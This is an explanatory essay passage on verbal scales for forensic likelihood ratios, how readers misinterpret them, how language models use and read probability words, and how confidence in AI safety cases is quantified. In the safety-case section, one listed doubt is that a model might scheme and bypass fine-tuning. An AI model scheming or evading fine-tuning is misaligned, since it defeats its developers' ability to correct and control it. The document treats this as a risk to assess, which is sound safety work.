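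Marquis and colleagues devised a scale for the University of Lausanne. SWGDAM (2025), a working group that recommends DNA laboratory standards to the FBI, has another. In January 2026, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026) introduced a new scale in England and Wales for use when data are limited or absent. The table shows the wording for the same ratio on each scale.

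| Ratio | ENFSI | Lausanne | SWGDAM | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak | Weak or limited | Limited | Slightly more probable |
| 50 | Moderate | Moderate | Limited | More probable |
| 500 | Moderately strong | Strong | Moderate | Much more probable |
| 5,000 | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Very much more probable |
| 50,000 | Very strong | Extremely strong | Strong | Above the scale |
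| 5 million | Extremely strong | Extremely strong | Very strong | Above the scale |

A likelihood ratio of 5,000 is "moderate" support under the American guidelines but "very strong" support in Lausanne. "Much more probable" means a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 on ENFSI's scale but 100 to 1,000 in England and Wales. The scale for England and Wales stops at 10,000 because the regulator doubts that a single observation could justify a ratio above even 1,000 without a good data set.

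SWGDAM chose its bands partly from experience with false support, where the ratio favours the wrong proposition. Most such cases fall in the "limited" band, and SWGDAM does not generally expect any in the "very strong" band. Turing's rule also limits how often false support can occur. If the alternative is true, the chance of getting a ratio of *x* or more is at most 1/*x*, because findings with such a ratio are at least *x* times as probable under the first proposition as under the alternative. Their total probability under the first proposition can't exceed 1, so under the alternative it can't exceed 1/*x*.

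The rule can be used to check examiners' words. "Strong support" for a common source implies a ratio of at least 1,000, so examiners should report it for at most one in every 1,000 pairs of bullets that came from different guns. If they report it for one in every 100 such pairs, the phrase is too strong.

*Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* used likelihood ratios to show that the verbal scale in use for firearms may overstate the evidence. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports likelihood ratios for face comparisons that are modest compared with what the phrases on published scales imply. It suggests that the very high ratios typical of DNA evidence influenced those scales. Some statisticians use "very strong" for a Bayes factor, a related measure, of only 30 to 100.

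### When "weak support" lowers belief

Even a scale with well-chosen bands can fail if readers take a phrase as support for the opposite conclusion. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, ran two experiments with undergraduates and people recruited online. Some participants read a number and others read the matching phrase: "weak or limited" support for 4.5, "moderately strong" for 450 and "very strong" for 495,000.

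Mock jurors considered the defendant slightly more guilty after reading the number 4.5, as they should, but less guilty after reading "weak or limited", according to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers. Martire calls this reversal the weak-evidence effect. The second experiment found no reversal when the weak evidence favoured the defence.

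In a follow-up in 2014, 404 students and online participants read a summary of a burglary trial with expert testimony. The weaker evidence had a ratio of 5.5 and the stronger evidence 5,500. The results appear in a review of 17 papers by Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*

| How the expert expressed the strength | Participants showing the weak-evidence effect |
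|---|---|
| Phrase only | 64% |
| Mark on a line between the two propositions | 38% |
| Phrase, with the whole scale and its numbers | 32% |
| Number only | 13% |

Showing the whole scale halved the error. The 13% among those who saw a number may partly reflect inattention, which is common in online experiments.

One plausible explanation is that "weak support" sounds like a criticism in ordinary English. A juror may also assume the prosecution would have produced stronger evidence if it could. This assumption would explain why weak evidence for the defence did not backfire, since the defence doesn't have to prove anything.

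SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited", partly because of these experiments. The change may not help much, because Martire's participants had read "weak or limited". SWGDAM acknowledges this and recommends adding a sentence to explain that limited support for one proposition does not mean more support for the other. Marquis and colleagues suggest splitting the conclusion in two, first stating which proposition the results support and then describing that support as weak. This makes the direction clear before the reader sees the word "weak", but Marquis and colleagues did not test it on readers.

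### How readers rank and weigh the phrases

Readers put the phrases in roughly the right order but do not distinguish them well. *Juror comprehension of forensic expert testimony* (Eldridge, 2019) reviews studies in which the average perceived strength rose along the scale but the answers for all the categories overlapped. Readers treated "weak" and "limited" as nearly interchangeable, as they did "strong", "very strong" and "extremely strong". They undervalued every category except the weakest.

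Most of these studies did not show participants the full scale, which makes the task harder. One study that did show it still found large differences between people, but had only 14 participants. Students' ratings put one set of terms used by forensic dentists in the reverse of the order the profession intended.

To compare readers' judgements with Bayes' theorem, researchers ask for their odds before and after the testimony. Dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the effective likelihood ratio. Someone who moves from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 50% (1 to 1) has used an effective ratio of 4, whatever number the expert gave.

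In nearly all the studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed, effective ratios were far weaker than the ones presented. A presented ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. In a 2021 experiment by Bali and colleagues, the intended ratio was 100, but the median effective ratio was below 10 for both numbers and phrases.

Readers may also divide the evidence into only two classes. In the 2013 study, people changed their beliefs more in response to a value of 450 than to 4.5, but no more in response to 495,000 than to 450. In another experiment, average beliefs were about the same for 5 and 55, and higher but about the same for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues propose a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. If they are right, a seven-step scale makes distinctions that most jurors do not use. However, they inferred the threshold by comparing studies,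 and no experiment has yet been designed to test it.

Some of the apparent undervaluing comes from the way researchers measured it. A participant who answers in whole percentages between 1 and 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, and one who starts at 50% can't show one above 99. Some of the rest may be sensible, because match probabilities usually leave out laboratory errors, which Eldridge says are generally far more common than coincidental matches. If a juror thinks the laboratory would wrongly report a match once in 500 cases, a reported match can't have a likelihood ratio above 500 for that juror, even if only one person in a million shares the profile.

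Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, found signs of this kind of discounting. They gave 541 online participants either DNA or shoeprint evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 or 1 million. Participants gave less weight to shoeprints than to DNA at the same stated strength. When people answered in odds, those who had read the strength as a likelihood ratio or a phrase gave similar weight to the weaker and stronger shoeprints. They may not have believed that a shoeprint could have a likelihood ratio of 1 million.

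### Formats and the prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Newman also compared evidence presented as a likelihood ratio, as the equivalent match probability (such as "1 in 100") and as a phrase. They showed participants two interpretations that were examples of the prosecutor's fallacy and asked whether each was correct. Bali and colleagues later gave participants one such interpretation.

| Format of the testimony | Accepted at least one of two fallacies (Thompson and Newman) | Accepted the single fallacy (Bali and colleagues) |
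|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 86% | 93% |
| Match probability | 78% | 74% |
| Phrase | 26% | 84% |

Phrases look much safer in the first study, but not in the second. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many people accepted a false statement because its wording resembled the testimony. Thompson and Newman's false statements contained numbers, so they looked less familiar to people who had read only a phrase.

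Fewer people commit the fallacy when nobody shows them a statement of it. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (2025), Thompson and colleagues showed participants a video of an expert giving a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard an explanation of what the ratio meant. The researchers excluded people who started from even odds from the count, because the fallacy and the correct calculation then give the same answer. Of the 272 participants who heard no explanation, 47 (17%) gave answers consistent with the fallacy, compared with 31 of the 232 (13%) who heard one. Only two people without the explanation and seven with it updated their odds correctly.

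The explanation may have contributed to the mistake. Its first example started from even odds, where the likelihood ratio equals the final odds, so confusing the two still gives the right answer. The example also used a likelihood ratio of 4 rather than the one in the case.

In another 2025 experiment, Bali and Martire gave people a whole expert report instead of an extract. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, the format of the conclusion had no significant effect on participants' assessments. All the versions expressed fairly strong evidence, with a ratio of about 1,000, so the experiment could not show whether a full report prevents the weak-evidence effect.

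The 17 papers in Morrison's review tested only phrases that described "support", not phrases such as "much more probable if the blood is the suspect's". This leaves a gap in the evidence, because England and Wales have adopted the "more probable" form, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes it as the usual way for examiners to report. This form states the comparison more fully than "weak support" does, so it might reduce the reversal, but an experiment would be needed to test that.

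### Number, phrase or both

Courts and professional bodies disagree about what the expert should say. In *R v T* (2010), a case about a shoe mark, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales objected to calculating a likelihood ratio from uncertain data about shoes. Morrison and colleagues call the ruling an infamous example of judges misunderstanding the ratio. The court's worry about poor data was still a reasonable one, and the regulator's new guidance addresses it by matching the format to the data:

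- With a sufficiently large, relevant and good data set, the expert reports the ratio itself, to one or two significant figures.
- With limited data, the expert reports an order of magnitude and a phrase.
- With experience alone, the expert reports a phrase and says that other experts are likely to differ.

The Forensic Science Regulator advises against exact figures when data are limited, because such figures would be falsely precise. It also forbids converting a phrase back into a number. Readers will find that rule hard to follow when a phrase is based on experience alone, because the published scale lists the same phrase beside a numerical range.

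SWGDAM requires a number in every case except some exclusions. A phrase is optional and must never appear alone. Providing a number is easier for DNA laboratories than for a handwriting examiner because they have large databases and software for calculating ratios. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* also puts the number first and describes the phrase as superfluous for anyone who understands the ratio.

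Marquis and colleagues list several arguments for using phrases. Many scientists are reluctant to give a number that they can't trace to hard data, and many readers are uncomfortable with mathematics. A standard phrase about "support" also encourages scientists to discuss the findings and leave the probability of guilt to the court. But they advise against giving a phrase alone, because readers can't combine phrases. Two independent findings with "moderate" support each have a likelihood ratio between 10 and 100, so their combined ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000. On ENFSI's scale, that could be "moderately strong" or "strong".

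Numbers based on experience can be badly wrong. In one study that Morrison and colleagues cite, handwriting examiners' estimates of how common certain features were differed from the measured frequencies by 20 percentage points on average. If a feature occurs in 5% of writers and an examiner guesses 25%, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 4, assuming the suspect always writes that way. When the ratio is reported as a phrase, the error still changes the conclusion from "moderate" to "weak", but it is harder to notice.

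Experts also disagree about printing the whole scale. Marquis and colleagues oppose it because readers may compare the finding with stronger evidence in other cases and dismiss it, even though a small likelihood ratio can settle a case that is already nearly decided. They prefer a table showing how the ratio would change several prior odds. SWGDAM and the English regulator want the whole scale in the report. The 2014 experiment supports printing it, at least for weak evidence, although giving the number alone worked even better. In two earlier studies, charts for converting prior into posterior probabilities did not bring readers closer to the correct answer.

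### The same ratio in assurance cases

Assurance engineers can use the likelihood ratio to judge whether a test result says much about a claim. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend confirmation measures, which show how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One that they use, named after the statistician I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

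log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

C is the claim and ¬C means that the claim is false. Good called this logarithm the weight of evidence. The weights of independent findings add up. With logarithms to base 10, findings with ratios of 10 and 100 have weights of 1 and 2, so their combined weight is 3, which corresponds to a ratio of 1,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the weight to check that the evidence is good enough to use. If it is, they use a different quantity as the confidence in the claim: P(C | E), the probability that the claim is true given the evidence. This probability also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand.

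In one example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, and the evidence is that tests exercised the code to a specified level. If the tests would reach this level 95% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 19 and its weight, the base-10 logarithm, is 1.28. On ENFSI's scale, this is "moderate" support in every row of the table.

| Confidence before the tests | Strength of the test evidence | Confidence after the tests |
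|---|---|---|
| 10% | Moderate | 68% |
| 50% | Moderate | 95% |
| 90% | Moderate | 99.4% |

A label for the strength of evidence therefore can't be used as a label for confidence. Evidence can give "moderate support" when confidence in the program is 99.4%, and "strong support" when the probability that the blood was the suspect's is 2%. A safety reviewer who read "strong support" as "high confidence" would commit the prosecutor's fallacy.

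The two fields also define the alternative differently. A forensic scientist usually compares two specific accounts, but both may be false, and the ratio doesn't measure support for a third. In an assurance case, ¬C covers every way the claim could be false, which makes it possible to calculate a probability for the claim but makes P(E | ¬C) harder to estimate. For example, tests would probably expose a large block of unreachable code but might miss a few lines, so the assessor has to judge which kind of fault is more likely.

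The reverse misreading is to treat an assessor's final confidence as a measure of how good the tests were, which overrates them. An assessor who began at 90% would report 99.4%, while a sceptic who began at 10% would reach only 68% with the same results. If the two disagree about deployment, they need to discuss why their starting points were so far apart.

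## How language models use and read probability words

In the cases so far, a person chose the word and another person read it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do both. An engineer may use one to draft a technical report, and an executive may use another to summarise it. "Unlikely" in the report can then become "low risk" in the summary without anybody checking what probability either phrase stood for. Some researchers also want models to stand in for a panel of experts when estimating confidence in a safety case.

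Three questions about a model's confidence words are easy to confuse:

- Is the model's confidence accurate, so that about 80% of its answers with 80% confidence are correct?
- Does the model's word match its confidence?
- Does a person who reads the word arrive at roughly the same number?

If a model is 80% confident in an answer and writes "very likely", a reader may correctly take this to mean 80%. But if only half of such answers are correct, the reader will still be overconfident, and better wording can't fix that. Some models have been poorly calibrated. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

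### What models take the words to mean

In August 2026, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 language models to put a number on eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. They compared the answers with human averages from *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990), which pooled 20 studies of 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "likely" is 70%, for example, "very likely" is about 85%. This rule describes averages, so it may not hold for any one person.

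Each model received each word ten times under two prompts. One prompt asked only for a whole number from 0 to 100, and the other also asked for a short explanation. With the number-only prompt, the order of the words by average rating was the same for the models as for people, and the averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" matched closely. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

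The models' averages for the other words were slightly higher than people's. Petridis and colleagues report how far the averages for pairs of opposites fall short of 100, which is enough to calculate the difference.

| Pair | Sum of people's averages | Sum of models' averages | Average difference per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
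| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Impossible, certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 points |

These differences are small compared with those between people. In the intelligence experiment, the Dutch analysts' and cadets' lowest and highest answers for the same phrase were 64 points apart on average. The evidence that negative words such as "unlikely" are special is weak, although the paper's abstract stresses an upward bias for them. Answers for positive words were also higher, and the extra difference for negative words averaged only about two points. That extra difference was no longer statistically clear when the models had to explain their answers.

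The gap for "possible" is also hard to interpret because people split into two groups, with some placing the word near 0 and others near 50. An average of 37 describes few of them, and a model that answers 50 matches one of the groups. A membership function for each person would show this split, which a single number per word hides. Other pooled averages are higher. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) gives 42%, with a range from 17% to 89%, and another human table gives 46%, which would shrink the gap from 14 points to 5.

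Asking for an explanation usually made each model's own answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. For "possible", several of the larger models became less consistent. A few explanations showed that the model had misread the task. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and gpt-oss-20b sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt.

Petridis and colleagues also tested translation in both directions. They gave each model a number, asked for a word, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The returned number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, which is worse than they would have done by answering 50 every time.

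Some error is unavoidable when a scale has only a few words. If *k* words divide the scale into equal bands and the reader assumes the middle of the band, the average error is a quarter of a band's width, or 25/*k* percentage points. For evenly spread probabilities, a seven-word scale therefore produces an average error of at least 3.6 points, even when writer and reader agree on the range each word covers, and GPT-5.5's error was not much larger.

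This study tested the words in isolation, so it did not measure whether models' claims were right or how people understood their answers. Context may change the results. Petridis and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. This effect was much larger in models than in people. A model summarising a safety report could therefore strengthen or weaken an engineer's "likely", depending on whether its training data supported the claim.

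### How often an answer with "very likely" is right

A model can give the usual definition of "very likely" and still attach the phrase to answers that are often wrong. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the numerical values people give such phrases with values calculated from models' answers to quiz and exam questions. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results on science questions.

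| Phrase | Value for GPT-4o | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.000 | 0.920 |
| I think | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| Almost certain | 0.677 | 0.920 |
| Very likely | 0.355 | 0.853 |
| Likely | 0.000 | 0.655 |

Nobody asked GPT-4o for these numbers. The prompt told it to work uncertainty phrases into its answers, and a program then adjusted the value of each phrase until high values went with correct answers and low values with wrong ones. For a phrase with value *c*, the program minimises the average of

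−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*),

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the phrase always appeared alone, and nothing else constrained *c*, the best value would be the share of its answers that were correct. The method therefore tests accuracy and matching together. A low value for "very likely" could mean that the model was confident and wrong, or that it was unsure and used too strong a phrase.

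The values also vary too much to be the meanings of words. For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, "not completely confident" had a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. On the same medical questions, "likely" had a value of 0.997 and "highly likely" 0.008. The researchers used only 300 questions from each dataset, and eight of GPT-4o's 23 phrases have exactly the same value, 0.355, so many values probably rest on very few answers. The program also moves the values of phrases that share three-letter sequences closer together, so it treats "likely" as similar to "unlikely" but not to "probable". This effect is weak, but it matters most for rare phrases.

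The human values have different problems. Duan and colleagues compiled them in a table of 115 phrases, using three older studies and a pooled analysis, *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022). That analysis combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated the average probability people assigned to each of 35 expressions, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". For 29 of the 35, the studies' results differed by more than chance would explain.

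The three older studies recorded people's answers in different ways. Duan and colleagues took average probabilities from Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), but from Beyth-Marom (1982) they took the midpoint of the range that contained the middle half of the answers. These two methods can give different values for the same set of answers, because a few very low answers pull down an average but can leave the midpoint unchanged.

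Participants in the third study, by Wesson and Pulford (2009), used a scale from 1 to 7, which Duan and colleagues rescaled to 0 to 1. An average rating of 6.5 becomes (6.5 − 1)/6, or 0.92. This probably explains why "absolutely certain" has a lower value in the table than "certain" (0.96). "Don't know" becomes 0.43, although a person who says it is not estimating a 43% chance.

The final values are averages weighted partly by each study's "prominence", but the paper does not give the weights. It may also count Lichtenstein and Newman's study twice, because Vogel and colleagues had already included it.

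A difference of 5 or 10 points between the two columns therefore means little, and the paper's tolerance of 0.05 for calling two values aligned is too strict. But no reasonable way of pooling the human studies would lower the 85% for "very likely" to 36%. That gap comes from how GPT-4o used the phrase on these questions and from the fitting method.

In the study, the phrases did contain some information about correctness. With the human values, they separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics, the score was 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. Fitting the values to the model's own answers raised that score to about 0.6.

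### Training a model to match its words to its confidence

To test whether a word matches a model's confidence, researchers need a measure of that confidence that doesn't depend on the word. Models generate text with some randomness, so researchers commonly ask a model the same question many times and take its confidence to be high if the answers agree. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (October 2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues used this measure to train models to hedge.

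They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, then looked up a phrase for that share. They based the phrases on Vogel and colleagues, who published averages but no bands, so they set the cut-points themselves.

| Confidence | Phrase | Number of the other nine answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | 0 |
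| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | 1 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | 2 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 3 |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | 4 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | 5 or 6 |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | 7 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | 8 |
| 0.90 to 1 | Certain | 9 |

Suppose a model is asked ten times who directed a film. Eight answers name Woody Allen and the other two name two different people. For each Allen answer, seven of the other nine agree, so the confidence is 7/9, or 0.78, which is expressed as "quite likely." The researchers either had another model work the phrase into the answer, as in "It is quite likely that Woody Allen directed the film," or added a short sentence at the end, such as "It is quite likely." They then trained the original model on the rewritten answers.

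Nine comparisons give only a rough estimate. If the model would name Allen 80% of the time in the long run, the phrase would be "quite likely" in 30% of cases, "very likely" in 30%, "likely" in 24% and "certain" in 13%. Training on thousands of questions may reduce some of this noise.

A more serious problem is that the lowest phrases do not distinguish ignorance from disbelief. In the example, neither of the other two names matches any other answer, so the training sentences call it "impossible" that either person directed the film. If all ten answers named different people, every one would be called "impossible", although one of them might be right. In Jøsang's terms, the model's state is close to (0, 0, 1), but the phrase describes (0, 1, 0). After training, one model used "impossible" in 34% of its answers to the test questions and "almost impossible" in another 20%. "I don't know" would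 have described many of these answers better.

To score the result, Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 rate numerically how certain each hedged answer sounded. An answer's score is 1 minus the distance between this rating and the model's confidence. They averaged the scores within each tenth of the confidence scale and then across the tenths. A model that always sounds completely certain gets about 0.5, because its score on each answer equals its confidence in that answer.

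| Version | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, told to hedge when unsure | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, phrase at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, phrase within the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Training models to hedge worked much better than asking them to. The largest model's gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and its share of correct answers fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points when the phrase was within the sentence. A version that gave numbers instead of phrases scored 0.81, only slightly above the 0.78 for phrases.

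The method does not address accuracy, as Eikema and colleagues acknowledge. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times learns to call it "certain". The scoring also leaves out human readers. When the researchers replaced the phrases with a different list, the score was 0.80, but they had changed the examples in GPT-5's instructions to fit the new list. This shows that a model can learn either vocabulary, but not that a person without the list would understand either one.

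A model's probability words might still be useful even if they don't match ordinary English. If a model wrote "perhaps" only when it was nearly sure, regular users could learn what it meant. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for consistent meanings of this kind, specific to each model, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged how much a model's repeated answers agreed when it used that phrase, then checked how well the average predicted agreement on new questions.

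GPT-5's typical error was 11 points on questions from the same dataset and 26 points on questions from a different one. Most models ranked their phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but often only because sentences without a hedge kept their place in the ranking. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A published key to such a model's phrases would need a separate table for each subject.

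### What people make of the hedges

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) had four models answer in hedged sentences at five requested levels of confidence. Online workers then rated how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded, from 0 to 100, with five people rating each sentence.

To get a clean dataset, the researchers discarded ratings far from the average for the requested level. This left only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 sentences still had the required three. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer. But the filter also removed sincere disagreement, so the remaining ratings can't show how widely readers differ. They also can't show whether readers can tell how confident a model is, because the researchers had told the models which level to express.

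The ratings are still useful for checking automated judges. When Tao and colleagues used GPT-5 to score how certain the sentences sounded, its scores typically differed from the average human rating by about 17 points. A small program trained on human ratings reduced the difference to about 7. GPT-5's instructions came from an earlier study, and Eikema and colleagues adapted the same instructions for their judge. They checked that judge against 100 answers they had labelled themselves, and its ranking closely matched theirs. But their labels followed the same published averages as the training phrases, so the check gives little evidence of how untrained readers would judge the answers.

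Tao and colleagues then used their program to estimate how confident a model's answers would sound to people, and compared this with how often the answers were correct. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-5 mini's average gap was 48 points with an ordinary prompt, 34 when the prompt asked for hedges, and 29 when it asked for a number. On another set of questions, the gap was smaller with hedges (21 points) than with numbers (32). This test covers every step from the model's confidence to a simulated reader's interpretation, so a large gap can't be traced to a particular step.

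Readers also respond to more than the probability word. In a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which Petridis and colleagues describe, people overestimated how accurate models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, whether or not the answers were more accurate. A model could therefore choose the right probability word and still mislead its reader with an unnecessarily long explanation.

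## Reporting confidence in safety cases for advanced AI

Before a developer releases an AI model, someone has to judge how much confidence to place in its safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify that confidence for part of an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause serious cyber harm. They knew that many practitioners distrust such numbers and that Graydon and Holloway had found that some methods of calculating them give implausible answers. They chose Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 partly because its users check an argument's logic before they calculate anything.

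Barrett and colleagues worked on the part of the argument that deals with new kinds of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on the developer reacting quickly. The main claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three lower claims support this: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five days, and it shuts the model down within one day after that. Barrett and colleagues invented these details for illustration.

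### A panel of language models

Some of the lowest-level claims in a safety case follow directly from a test result, but others are forecasts. For example, whether the developer would shut the model down within a day depends on executives who would lose money by doing so. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available to judge such claims, so they used language models in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own.

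The panel consisted of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and asked it for a probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the process stopped. Otherwise, the copies saw the previous answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers varied least between rounds, although a copy can give consistent answers that are wrong. If the panel agrees in the first round, there is also no variation between rounds on which to base the weights.

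Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the questions dated from after 1 December 2023, and the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus users and was better calibrated on these questions. The researchers consider the comparison unfair to the panel because they used the site's final forecasts, which could draw on more than six months of extra news.

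Good calibration alone is weak evidence that forecasts are useful. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't. The panel also differed most from Metaculus on questions about complex political and organisational developments, and an executive's decision to shut down a profitable model is a development of that kind. Disagreement within the panel may be a useful warning, because answers tended to vary more on the questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

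Barrett and colleagues asked the panel about eight doubts listed in a published template for this kind of safety case. Seven received probabilities between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme and bypass fine-tuning, received 19%. Across ten runs of the process, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

An auditor could therefore repeat the calculation and get a similar answer, which is harder with human experts. But copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between 50 people with different backgrounds. The doubts are also vaguer than the Metaculus questions. "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed" received 69%, but it has no deadline and no test for whether it came true, so it is unclear what event the 69% refers to. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, alone or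 with help from models.

### Two rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby propose two rules for calculating confidence in a higher claim from the claims beneath it. Each step in the argument also has a side-claim, which explains why the lower claims or the evidence justify the higher one. The product rule multiplies confidence in the side-claim *W* by confidence in each of the lower claims *S*:

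P(C) = P(W) × P(S₁) × … × P(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts rule subtracts all the doubts from 1 and treats the result as a minimum:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P(W)) + (1 − P(S₁)) + … + (1 − P(Sₙ))]

The product rule assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule doesn't need that assumption, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one component fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances of failure, however the components are related. The rule therefore gives a minimum level of confidence, which is exact when no two components can fail together.

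The table applies both rules to the seven-day claim, using the researchers' invented values.

| Component | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Revision within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 |
| Shutdown within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| The three steps follow without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
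| Seven-day claim | | | 0.17 | 1.5 |

The product rule gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.80, or about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.35, so the other rule gives −0.35, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. This zero means that the rule can't guarantee any confidence in the claim, not that the claim is certainly false.

Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven components have the same confidence *p*, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%. The sum-of-doubts rule requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* is 99.29%. Under either rule, the assessor can have only about 0.7% doubt about each component, including the forecast of what executives would do under pressure. With 100 components, the product rule would require 99.95% confidence in each.

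Confidence in a large argument can be low even when confidence in each part is high. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that rests on three lower claims and a side-claim, each with confidence of 0.99. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 0.96 in the claim. If each of the four components rests on four more, and so on, confidence at the top falls to 0.85 after two levels, 0.52 after three and about 0.07 after four. At four levels the argument rests on 256 items, and the sum-of-doubts rule gives a confidence of zero.

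These results partly reflect the rules' strictness. Suppose the developer detected an attack after two days, revised the safety case in three and shut the model down in one. The seven-day claim would be true, since the whole response took six days, but the rules would count it as a failure because detection took longer than a day. The same budget and staff may also support all three steps, so if one step works, the others probably will too. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, the chance that all seven components hold would be 0.6, the confidence in the weakest one.

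Bloomfield and Rushby expect reasonable estimates to lie between the results of the two rules, here between 0 and 0.17. This range is too pessimistic when components tend to succeed or fail together. But Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors adjust or override the calculation, for example when a longer argument is stronger because it takes smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

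A different argument could also raise confidence. Barrett and colleagues mention two ways to detect new attacks: automated analysis of chat groups on the dark web, and information shared by companies' security teams. If only one of these needs to be adequate, and each independently has a 0.6 chance of being adequate, confidence that at least one is adequate is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. Replacing the first 0.6 in the table with 0.84 raises the final figure from 0.17 to 0.24, which is still low because the other six components haven't changed.

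### What to call 0.17

"Low confidence" would be a poor label for this result, because many readers would take it to mean that the developer would probably fail to stop an attack in time. The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The 0.17 is the chance that all seven components hold, if they are independent. The other 0.83 includes cases in which the developer would still meet the deadline. The 0.83 also combines evidence against the claim with gaps in the evidence, which the triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty would separate.

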